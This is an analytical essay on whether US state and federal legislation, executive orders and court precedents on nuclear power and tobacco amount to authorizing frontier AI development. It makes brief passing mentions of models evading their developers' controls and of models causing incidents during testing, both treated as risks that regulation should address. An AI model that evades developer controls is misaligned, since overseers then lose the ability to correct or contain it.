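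A licensing rule has the same form. If D stood for "the scientist holds a licence", the formula would describe Britain's prohibition on creating embryos without one. The two schemes differ in who can make D true. A frontier developer can do it alone by sending a form and a payment, whereas the British scientist needs approval from a committee, which may refuse.

A rule can still imply permission without logically granting it. Most people take a sign reading "No dogs without a lead" to mean that dogs on leads are welcome. Section 1428 similarly suggests that a company with its paperwork in order may develop frontier models in New York. This is the closest either state's law comes to a sentence granting permission. The fee adds to the impression because the regulated companies pay for the office, which would lose this funding if they all stopped development.

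The permission that section 1428 suggests is nonetheless limited. Because of the savings clause, it does not protect a developer from other state laws. Nor does the RAISE Act expressly override local laws, whereas SB 53 stops cities from regulating how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. If New York City banned frontier training, a developer could argue that the state had implicitly taken over the subject, but the Act does not say so.

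### What registration makes possible later

In 2026, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argued for registration regimes for frontier models. In her view, governments need legal infrastructure, meaning the means of making and applying rules, as well as the rules themselves. A register provides some of that infrastructure. With it, a government knows which developers to question after an accident, and it can later require them to meet a safety standard to be on the register.

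New York's scheme fits this argument fairly well. From 2028 the office must report every year on safety incidents and recommend any changes to the Act. If legislators wanted to require a licence, they could amend section 1428 to let the office reject or revoke a statement on stated grounds. Licensing bills in Congress would create a similar power at the federal level.

Registration could also make refusal less likely. Once companies have filed, paid and operated for several years, they can point to a clean record, as supporters of embryo research did in 1990 after five years of voluntary licensing. Either way, a register that keeps a later refusal possible is not itself a decision to let development go ahead. Hadfield's argument gives even people who are undecided about frontier AI a reason to value such a register.

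On 15 May 2026 Gounardes introduced *Senate Bill S10456* (2026) in the New York State Senate to add a standard. The bill would require the office to set minimum standards for frontier AI frameworks by 1 July 2028 "to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The office would consult academics, civil society and developers, and review its rules every year.

S10456 would restore part of what the chapter amendment removed, in a different form. The June 2025 bill banned unreasonably risky models and left a court to apply the ban. Under S10456, officials would write detailed requirements for companies' plans, which would partly answer Hochul's complaint about specificity. A company with an inadequate framework would be breaking the law, but the office still could not veto a particular model. The bill also suggests that its sponsor did not think the Act already required such standards.

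In early June 2026, S10456 was still in the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee. If both houses don't pass it by the end of December, it will lapse with the two-year legislative session, and Gounardes would have to reintroduce it.

### The Act in the 2026 election

In 2026 Bores ran for Congress in New York's 12th district, the Manhattan seat Jerry Nadler was giving up. He told voters that the RAISE Act had made him a target. According to Fox News, he described a $100 million advertising campaign against him, funded by AI industry leaders including OpenAI's president. On 23 June he lost the Democratic primary to Micah Lasher, another member of the Assembly (Strauss 2026, *‘Mensch of Manhattan’ Lasher wins over Bores in fight for Nadler’s seat*).

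The New York State Assembly's *A06453 Summary* lists Lasher, the winner, first among the bill's co-sponsors. Voters who wanted the RAISE Act could therefore choose either man, and its opponents had no reason to prefer Lasher, so the result doesn't show that voters rejected the Act or cared little about it.

AI did become an election issue in a broader sense. NPR's *New York primary could forecast future for Democrats* (2026) listed the role of big technology companies in elections among the night's divisive questions, alongside Israel and the desire for younger politicians. That dispute is about who pays for campaigns, so a voter could resent the industry's money and still support its development of frontier models, or the reverse.

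Even a win for Bores would have been poor evidence of a mandate. Only Democrats in one district could vote, the race was crowded, and the Act had not yet taken effect. Bores was asking for safety rules, so a win would have shown some support for regulating frontier developers. It would not have shown whether those voters wanted the developers to continue, because his bill would have let them train their models in any case.

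## Bills in the US Congress: override, licence or ban

As of early December 2026, no federal statute specifically regulates the training or release of frontier models, though developers must obey general laws such as those on fraud, computer crime and exports. Congress came closest to endorsing frontier development in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which directs federal agencies to coordinate and fund AI research to maintain the United States' lead. Congress enacted it as part of a defence bill, overriding a veto by President Trump that was unrelated to AI, nearly two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The act encourages AI research in general, much as California's plan for a public computing cluster does, and its supporters can hardly have been deciding about models that did not yet exist.

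Members have since proposed many bills. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. Two days earlier, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) had reported that consensus was hard to reach and that Trump still opposed regulation. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing their leaders for a vote on their own AI bill, according to Solender (2026) in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. Bills not passed by 3 January 2027, when this Congress ends, will lapse.

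A federal override would stop states from prohibiting frontier AI development. A licensing law would let a federal official refuse permission case by case, and a ban would prohibit it for everyone.

### The moratorium that the Senate struck out

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill by 215 votes to 214. One provision would have barred states for ten years from enforcing almost any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models and systems. It exempted general laws that treat AI like everything else, and laws that make AI easier to deploy. It created no federal rules to replace the state ones. If it had become law, Congress would have been the only legislature in the country that could ban frontier AI, or even require companies to publish a safety plan, until 2035.

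The House vote is poor evidence that members wanted this provision. The bill passed by one vote, and two weeks later Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who had voted for it, said she had not known the provision was there and would have voted no.

In the Senate, Ted Cruz of Texas tied the moratorium to broadband funding, because a budget bill may contain only provisions that affect federal spending or revenue. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with him, then abandoned the compromise. Early on 1 July 2025 she moved to strike the moratorium, and the Senate agreed by 99 votes to 1. Cruz voted to remove it, and Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote against.

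Senators therefore held a recorded vote on whether states should keep the power to refuse AI, and almost all of them voted to keep it. They were less committed than the margin suggests, because the moratorium's supporters had nothing to gain by holding out once the compromise had collapsed. The debate had also mostly concerned children's safety online, musicians' control over their voices and consumer protection, and no state yet had a law on frontier models. The Senate preserved the states' power without considering whether anyone should use it to stop frontier training. Less than three months later, California used that power to pass SB 53.

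### The order of December 2025

Republican leaders tried again in the autumn, with the annual defence bill, and failed. On 11 December 2025 Trump instead signed an executive order against state AI laws. In it he told the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge the laws in court and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. He also told agencies to consider withholding some federal funds from states with such laws, and asked his advisers to draft a bill that would override the laws.

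An executive order cannot preempt a state statute by itself. State laws stay in force until a court finds that they conflict with the Constitution or a valid federal law, and no federal frontier law existed for SB 53 to conflict with. The task force could argue that a state was burdening interstate commerce, but that case is harder to win. SB 53 took effect on schedule, three weeks after the order.

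The order is good evidence that the president wanted development to go ahead with few restrictions. It is also evidence that he could not arrange this alone, because he asked for a bill.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, answered that request on 4 June 2026 with a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* that the draft would have preempted state limits on AI development for three years. States could have continued to regulate deployment, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong. For example, a state could have told its hospitals not to use a model.

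The American draft would have removed the power to refuse the development of frontier models. The European AI Act does roughly the reverse, since it protects the sale of models against national restrictions and mostly doesn't regulate training.

The draft bill also contained federal duties resembling those of SB 53. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted some differences, for example that a catastrophic risk did not have to involve a single incident. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quoted a safety group's complaint that the plan did too little to counter "dangers of advanced AI". Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported that the White House had been sceptical of any approach that put strict requirements on companies.

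### Why an override comes closer to permission

A federal duty to publish a safety framework could coexist with a Californian ban on frontier training. But under a federal override of state law, a judge would have to refuse to enforce the ban, and a company could go on training.

The American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, writing in 1913, would have called the company's position an immunity, meaning that another party lacks the legal power to change what the company may do. This is close to the point on von Wright's scale where toleration becomes a right, because the higher authority now prevents others from interfering. A disclosure duty does not give the company this protection.

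Even so, an override does not necessarily imply permission. Congress sometimes stops states from legislating against conduct that it has itself prohibited. In *Arizona v. United States* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a state penalty for immigrants who failed to carry registration papers, although this was already a federal offence, because the federal government had taken over the whole subject, including the prohibitions. Congress could in theory ban frontier training and also bar states from banning it.

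What an override shows about permission therefore depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws it overrides. The 2025 moratorium would have put nothing in their place. Congress would have removed everyone else's power to refuse without using its own, which is hard to describe as taking no position. The Great American AI Act would have imposed disclosure duties, and its sponsors could say that they wanted a single set of rules while Congress worked out better ones, which is a reasonable aim. But for three years it too would have prevented states from refusing.

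Obernolte and Trahan narrowed the override when they turned part of the draft into the FRONTIER Act in July. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the override now covered only the catastrophic-risk issues that the federal framework addressed, and states kept their authority over child safety, privacy and consumer protection. The change won over Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had objected to the June version. The narrowing made much less difference to whether states could refuse to allow frontier training, because catastrophic risk is the main reason a state would have for refusing. California's bar on local laws also covers catastrophic risk.

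### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico obtained a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. It would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Outside evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and examine the laboratories periodically. The laboratories could pay them, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have 72 hours to report it.

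The draft would arguably make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today, as Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, an article in the newsletter Transformer. One of his two reasons is that the Commerce Department could block a model only by going to a federal court, where it would have to make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. The judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators, and would have to consider the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public.

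The rest of Hashim's argument concerns the states. The draft would override SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315. It would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the July FRONTIER Act would not have done. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, concluded that court orders restricting frontier development would probably become harder to get.

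Hashim is right about the states. A state attorney general can now ask a judge for an injunction under general business law without proving that fifty people are in imminent danger, and California's November suit against OpenAI shows that at least one state is willing to go to court. The draft would add a federal power, because the Commerce Department currently has no statutory authority to ask a judge to stop a dangerous release. Whether blocking a model would become harder overall depends on who would act sooner, the states under their old powers or the department under its new one, and nobody has yet stopped a frontier model by either route.

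Calvin also objected that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving a model available. This objection seems weaker, because the government would have to prove an imminent risk of mass casualties before the judge weighed anything else, and a judge who had accepted that proof would be unlikely to ignore the risk.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", which the company had been advocating since June. After the criticism, Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, conceded that the preemption language was "not precise enough", promised to revise it, and suggested that later policy proposals would deal with some of the other issues. Hashim himself credited the draft with good security provisions and ways of handling containment failures and automated AI research that the FRONTIER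 Act lacked.

Hashim's complaint about rigidity may matter most to the question of whether the draft authorizes AI development. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or decide what counts as a safe model, and the states could not step in, so only Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim pointed out that Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, thinks AI systems might be improving themselves without human help as early as 2027, and Congress has taken longer than that to legislate on much easier subjects.

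Among the proposals that contain an override, Anthropic's draft comes nearest to granting permission. Except in a provable emergency, a developer would have something close to a right to develop and release its models, valid against the states and, for most purposes, the federal government.

### The FRONTIER Act licenses the auditors

A bill can also combine an override with a real power to refuse. In September 2026 Senate negotiators were working on a draft that combined a duty of care for AI companies, a federal power to block unsafe models and an override of state AI laws, as Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. The FRONTIER Act that Obernolte introduced in July with Trahan and four other members is the same kind of bill. The House referred it to committee on 23 July, and it was still there in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925*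 (2026).

The July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), sorts developers by revenue and AI spending. A "large" developer has had more than $50 million in revenue over three years and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. It must publish a frontier AI framework that meets federal minimum requirements, and hire an outsider each year to check that it is following the framework. A "very large" developer has had more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion on AI. An independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, also reviews its safety practices.

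So the bill would license auditors rather than developers. Officials would check that an auditor was independent of the industry and had sound methods, and the auditor would then assess the developer. An auditor could lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had spotted the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

Under the bill's definition, a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an acceptable level when a model's anticipated benefits outweigh the remaining catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. Suppose a model has a one in 10,000 chance of causing an accident that kills a million people, which amounts to 100 expected deaths. If medical research with the same model would save 200 lives, then by simple arithmetic the benefits of releasing it outweigh the risk.

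The bill doesn't require that arithmetic, and a cautious auditor could give extra weight to the worst outcomes. But under any version of the test, the auditor must judge whether a frontier model is worth its dangers, a judgment that SB 53 and the RAISE Act leave to the company. By adopting this standard, Congress would accept that companies may impose some risk of catastrophe on the public in return for large enough benefits. That is much closer to authorizing frontier AI than requiring companies to publish documents is. The definition doesn't require the auditor to consider whether the people who bear the risk would also benefit.

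The July text defines a frontier model by the same threshold as the state laws, 10^26 operations, and lets officials raise that threshold by regulation but not lower it. It requires them to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, though such advances are a reason to lower the threshold. The Claude models of 2026 that fall below the threshold would have stayed outside the definition until Congress amended the law.

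Trahan has since revised the bill. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the new version keeps independent verification and the government's power to block dangerous models, but has no binding federal safety standards and no longer overrides stronger state laws. Obernolte has not formally joined it, although Trahan has said the two are still talking.

### The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act

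Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December 2026, as Targeted News Service recorded. It would require a developer to obtain approval before releasing an advanced model. In the House, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, had published an outline of their SAFE AI Act on 19 November and followed it with a discussion draft. Like the revised FRONTIER Act, both proposals would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department. The main differences, as Hashim and colleagues describe them, are these:

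| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer needs | Evaluation, with no binding federal safety standard | Approval before release | Models that meet government safety standards |
| Power to block a dangerous model | Yes | Yes | Yes, including early emergency orders |
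| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force |

The bills differ most in what happens when the regulator does nothing. Under Schiff's MONITOR Act, an unapproved model stays off the market, just as an unlicensed embryo experiment stays illegal in Britain. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, the Commerce Secretary would have to step in to block a model, so one that had met the standards could presumably go ahead if the Secretary did not act. A short-staffed regulator would therefore delay releases under the MONITOR Act but let them through under the SAFE AI Act draft. Every model on sale under the MONITOR Act would also have strong permission from a public body that could have withheld it.

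Neither bill would require developers to get permission to train a model. The MONITOR Act's approval applies to release. Under the SAFE AI Act draft, government evaluators would test a model earlier, before the company used it internally. That timing matters a good deal after a summer in which models caused their worst incidents during testing. The draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models improve or on the resources used to develop them.

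Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could ban fully automated AI research by combining these powers with the power to require human oversight. If they are right, the draft would let CAISI refuse permission at the development stage, which none of the enacted laws does. But the companies would apparently set the limits themselves, so much would depend on whether CAISI could reject a limit that was too generous.

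The sponsors expect development to continue. In the statement announcing the outline, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Beyer hoped to "usher in an age of responsible AI innovation", and Maloy wanted companies to show that they had "done their homework" before their systems were widely used. Jacobs described the emergency power as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". She called the proposal a floor for state laws, not a ceiling, so states could still prohibit what federal law allows.

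The emergency power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would not take effect for 18 months. If Congress passed the draft in early 2027, companies would release models for another year and a half before the safety standards applied.

A vote for any of these bills would still differ from the British votes on embryo research. A member who rejected the MONITOR Act would leave companies free to release whatever they liked, while a member who supported it would give a regulator the power to refuse releases and let the regulator decide later whether to use it. Congress would be delegating the decision about what to permit, though it clearly has the power to make that decision itself. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress prohibit people from growing marijuana at home for their own medical use, and a training run that costs hundreds of millions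 of dollars has a far more obvious connection with interstate commerce.

### Federal review without a statute

Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. That approach grew out of agreements and executive orders. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the body now called CAISI access to their major models before release. President Biden had already ordered developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, a threshold California and New York later adopted. He relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government collect information from industry. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

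In 2026 President Trump moved partway back towards oversight. He signed an executive order on AI safety a few days before the Great American AI Act draft appeared, according to Axios. On 29 September he signed another, and the White House announced an accord with the industry. Vice President JD Vance used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them (Robles, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*, 2026). The September order also replaced the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026).

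Days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", after meeting the heads of the largest AI companies the week before (CBS News, *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*, 2026). Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vance and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). The Force has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

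The legal basis for this is thin. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court held that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills without authority from Congress or the Constitution. An order can tell federal employees to review models that companies hand over, but it cannot by itself make it illegal to release a model without their approval. A company that missed the December deadline would not be breaking any statute on frontier AI. Most companies will probably comply anyway, because the government buys their products and controls where chips may be sent. Hashim attributes the caution of Anthropic's draft bill to the company's experience as a target of "a capricious executive branch".

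The president has expressed much stronger approval of frontier AI development than anything in SB 53. He won a national election, knows what the companies are building, and has enthusiastically announced an era of superintelligence. One could argue that this amounts to the authorization no legislature has given, but authorization requires a real option to refuse, and a president who depends on the companies' cooperation has only a limited one. He can persuade companies, cancel their contracts or invoke emergency powers that a court might not uphold. His successor could also quickly drop the whole arrangement, as Trump did with Biden's order.

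The MONITOR Act would give the same kind of review a legal basis. A regulator's refusal would bind the company, and the regulator's approval would count as permission under an act of Congress.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) reported that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits. The bill would also pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

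The precursor provision prohibits earlier signs of superintelligence, which lets the government act sooner than it could under a ban on superintelligence alone. Developers do not know exactly what a model will be able to do until they have trained it, so the narrower ban might take effect only after somebody had built a superintelligence. A definition based on traits can also cover a highly capable model that took fewer than 10^26 operations to train.

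The disadvantage, as in Reason's headline, is that if existing systems already have some of the listed traits, members would be voting to outlaw products that people use at work every day. The Archbishop of York noted in 1990 that research is much harder to stop once it is under way, and members would face the same pressure here, backed by more money.

Neither chamber has voted on the bill. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. The SAFE AI Act draft could lead to much the same result through CAISI's powers, so the strictest licence and the narrowest ban now differ fairly little. Sanders has continued to seek broader limits, and recently declared a national emergency over AI and urged Congress to pause advanced development and ban superintelligence, according to Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With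 New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026).

### Whether silence is a decision

Congress has had a proposed ban before it since September and has let development continue. Someone who sees this as strong permission can point out that Congress certainly knows about frontier AI. Schiff asked in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026) whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel", and complained that its past inaction had left technology companies to regulate themselves.

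But individual members can consider a question without Congress deciding it. A few party leaders and committee chairs control which bills reach the floor. House members can force a vote with a petition, but it needs 218 signatures, and supporters of a bill introduced in September of an election year have had little time to collect them. In every Congress, the great majority of bills die in committee, including many with little opposition.

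Enoch Powell's bill against embryo research ran out of time after the Commons had backed its principle. Its failure was not a decision to permit the research, since most of the members who voted wanted the opposite. The superintelligence ban has much less visible support than Powell's bill had, but that support has not been tested.

The argument from silence also supports too many conclusions. This Congress has not held a floor vote on override or licensing bills either. If inaction is a decision, then Congress has decided that frontier development is permitted, that states may prohibit it, and that no federal official should review it. When interpreting a statute in *Pension Benefit Guaranty Corp. v. LTV Corp.* (1990), the Supreme Court warned that people can draw "several equally tenable inferences" from a failure to legislate.

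Congress's silence means more when it lasts and when members have a practical way to end it. If Congress heard about incidents like those of 2026 for years and did nothing, even though a ban had been drafted and leaders were willing to schedule it, its members would share more of the responsibility for what companies built in the meantime. They still wouldn't have authorized it, just as a city council that never gets round to discussing a dangerous junction hasn't approved the accidents there, even though it is to blame for them.

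Hashim and colleagues note that Democrats will control Congress from January. Trump could veto whatever they pass, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of both houses. Sanders and Casar will have to reintroduce their bill. If a ban gets a floor vote and loses, its opponents will have voted to let frontier development continue, and the vote will produce the first list of members who have done so.

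## Would a court infer permission? Nuclear power and tobacco in the United States

If a frontier model injures someone before Congress acts on any of these bills, a judge may have to decide whether a state legislature had already approved the model's release. American courts have heard similar arguments about nuclear power and cigarettes, and in both fields the Supreme Court found that Congress had decided to let the activity continue. When a court infers such a decision from the structure or purpose of statutes that never state it, lawyers call it implied authorization.

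### Nuclear power under licence

The federal government had a monopoly on nuclear technology until Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which let private companies build and run reactors under federal licences. A utility needs a permit to build a plant and a separate licence to operate it. In the 1970s the Atomic Energy Commission's staff and a committee of experts reviewed each application, and a three-member board then held a public hearing. The board could issue a construction permit only if it found reasonable assurance that the company could build and run the plant without undue risk.

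Opponents of two plants took the Commission to court. In Vermont, an environmental group objected that the Commission had excluded radioactive waste disposal from the Vermont Yankee plant's licence hearing. In Michigan, one set of opponents raised 119 environmental objections to two reactors at Midland, 17 of them about whether saving electricity would make the reactors unnecessary. An appeals court ruled against the Commission in both cases, and all seven Supreme Court justices who took part voted to reverse those rulings. In *Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council*, Justice William Rehnquist (1978) held that judges may not impose procedures on agencies beyond those that Congress requires.

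Lawyers mostly remember the case for that holding. *The Story of Vermont Yankee* (Metzger, 2005) ranks it among the most important on the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how federal agencies make decisions. But near the end of his opinion, Rehnquist also wrote that nuclear power might or might not one day be cheap and safe, but "Congress has made a choice to at least try nuclear energy". Federal judges could not reopen that choice while reviewing a permit. Congress or the states would have to decide whether it had proved wrong.

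Rehnquist did not have to infer much. Congress had created licences to build and operate reactors, and the Act said that it wanted "widespread participation" in developing atomic energy. In 1957 Congress also passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limits what the industry must pay after an accident. A judge who wanted to write the same sentence about California and frontier AI would find no licence and no limit on liability in SB 53. The judge could cite the findings about AI's benefits and the plan for a public computing cluster, but these are much weaker evidence of a choice.

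### What the states could still refuse

Congress's choice did not require anyone to build a reactor. The utility at Midland won in the Supreme Court but still abandoned its nuclear plant in 1984, and later converted the site to burn gas.

The choice also did not oblige the states to accept reactors. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear plants until the federal government had approved a permanent way to dispose of their waste. Two utilities argued that the Atomic Energy Act preempted this moratorium, but the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the moratorium in *Pacific Gas & Electric Co. v. State Energy Resources Conservation and Development Commission* (1983). *California Need Not Go Nuclear* (Tarlock, 1983) reports that the decision surprised many observers.

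Justice Byron White explained that Congress had given the federal government sole authority over nuclear safety and left the states to decide whether they needed more power stations and which kinds were worth the money. California could not lawfully have imposed its moratorium out of fear of radiation. But its legislators said they were worried about cost, because a reactor with nowhere to put its spent fuel might have to shut down. White accepted this explanation and declined to investigate whether it was their real motive. He wrote that a federal licence showed only that a plant was safe, not that building it was "economically wise".

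The utilities also pointed out that Congress wanted to promote nuclear power. White agreed, but concluded that Congress had left the states enough authority for development to be "slowed or even stopped for economic reasons". Justice Harry Blackmun, who agreed with the result, would also have let a state refuse new plants on safety grounds. A legislature can therefore authorize, encourage and license an activity and still leave other governments free to block it.

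The case also exposes a weakness in laws that preempt only rules about catastrophic risk, as the July version of the federal FRONTIER Act would have done. A state that wanted to stop frontier training could cite electricity prices or lost jobs, and a court that followed White would not ask whether legislators' real concern was catastrophic risk. But courts don't always follow him. In 2013 a federal appeals court struck down Vermont laws that gave the legislature a veto over the Vermont Yankee plant, because the record showed that legislators were worried about radiation.

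### Six statutes about smoking

The court inferred much more in the tobacco case. In 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) restricted the sale and marketing of cigarettes to protect young people. It reasoned that nicotine is a drug and a cigarette is a device for delivering it, so the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938 applied to both. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four that Congress had not given the agency this power.

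Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for the majority, reasoned that if the 1938 Act covered cigarettes, the FDA would have to ban them. The Act required the agency to keep a device off the market unless there was reasonable assurance that it was safe for its intended use, and the FDA had itself found that tobacco killed more than 400,000 Americans a year. But Congress had passed six laws on tobacco and health since 1965 without banning cigarettes. Those laws required warning labels, took cigarette advertisements off radio and television, ordered reports on addiction, and made some federal grants conditional on states banning sales to minors. O'Connor wrote that the "collective premise of these statutes" was that tobacco would stay on sale. A ban would contradict that premise, so she concluded that the 1938 Act could not apply to tobacco.

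This is the best judicial support for the idea that a legislature permits what it regulates. Someone could make the same argument about SB 53, which also assumes that companies will keep releasing frontier models.

O'Connor had much more than a premise to rely on, though. In the 1965 labelling law Congress declared a policy of protecting commerce "to the maximum extent" consistent with informing consumers. The law also barred anyone from requiring other health statements on cigarette packets. The FDA had told Congress for decades that it had no authority over ordinary cigarettes, and Congress had legislated on that understanding. In 1964 Anthony Celebrezze, the health secretary, had also warned Congress that putting smoking products under the 1938 Act "might well completely outlaw at least cigarettes". He thought Americans would not accept a ban after their experience of Prohibition.

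Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court's four dissenters, thought the majority had misread both sets of laws. He argued that the 1938 Act let the FDA choose the remedy that did the least harm. Suppose that unregulated smoking kills four people in a thousand, regulated smoking kills one, and a ban kills two because smokers turn to the black market. Breyer could not see why Congress would want an agency to choose the ban.

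Breyer also called the later laws "critically ambivalent". They were equally consistent with the majority's theory that Congress had ratified the FDA's lack of authority and with a Congress that wanted to leave the question as it was. Congress had rejected bills to give the FDA power over tobacco and, after 1995, bills to take that power away. A 1997 statute even provided that nothing in it should affect the question of whether the FDA had any such authority. Breyer relied on the same warning about inferences from congressional silence that undermines the claim that Congress has approved frontier AI by failing to ban it.

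Breyer was right that the rejected bills prove little, and O'Connor wrote that the Court was not relying on them. Her argument from the laws that passed is harder to dismiss, but most of what made it persuasive is missing from frontier AI law. California's officials have not spent decades denying to legislators that they have any power over AI companies, and SB 53 does not set a policy of protecting the industry "to the maximum extent".

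The majority also decided only that a particular agency could not regulate tobacco, not that cigarette companies had permission to harm people. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the Supreme Court had held that the labelling laws blocked some claims that companies should have given stronger warnings, but that smokers could still sue for fraud. In 1998, two years before Brown & Williamson won its case, it and the other large manufacturers had agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion to settle their lawsuits. A legislature's assumption that a product will stay on sale evidently does not prevent its sellers from having to pay very large sums for selling it.

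### The Tobacco Control Act of 2009

Congress eventually gave the FDA authority over tobacco in the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* (2009). One of the Act's stated purposes is "to continue to permit the sale of tobacco products to adults", with measures to keep them from minors. The Act also forbids the FDA from banning all cigarettes or requiring their nicotine to be reduced to zero, so only Congress can take those steps. The explicit permission to sell tobacco is strong permission in von Wright's sense, and SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no similar statement.

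Yet Congress did not want the companies to advertise that permission as approval. It found that if manufacturers said or implied that the FDA had approved or inspected a product, or that the product met FDA standards, consumers were "likely to be confused and misled". They might think the agency endorsed the product, or that regulation had made it less harmful. The Act therefore prohibits companies from telling consumers that the FDA has approved or endorsed a tobacco product, or considers it safe. Companies also may not claim that a product is safer because the FDA regulates it or because it complies with the FDA's rules.

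Tobacco companies challenged the last of these prohibitions, among other parts of the Act, as a violation of free speech. A federal judge in Kentucky agreed on this point, but in *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. USA* (2012), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling and upheld the prohibition. On 22 April 2013, the Supreme Court declined to hear the companies' appeal, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Discount Tobacco City & Lottery v. United States of America* (2012).

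Congress thus permitted the sale of cigarettes but refused to endorse them. Critics of frontier AI laws can cite its finding as evidence that the public may mistake regulation for endorsement, although the finding reflects legislators' judgement about tobacco and does not measure what people believe about AI. SB 53 has no rule specifically against a developer advertising its model as "California-approved", but its ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk might cover such a claim, as might ordinary false advertising law.

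A developer could not easily rely on the 2009 Act in court, because Congress stated that nobody should read it as setting "a precedent with regard to any other industry".

### When judges want explicit words

Other Supreme Court cases weigh against inferring permission. William Greene, an aeronautical engineer, lost his job with a defence contractor in 1953 after the Navy withdrew his access to secret information. Officials had relied partly on informants he could not question. The government argued that Congress had approved the clearance programme by funding it. In *Greene v. McElroy* (1959), Chief Justice Earl Warren answered that funding was not enough where the procedure might violate the Constitution. Authorization had to be explicit, he wrote, because explicit action requires "careful and purposeful consideration by those responsible for enacting and implementing our laws".

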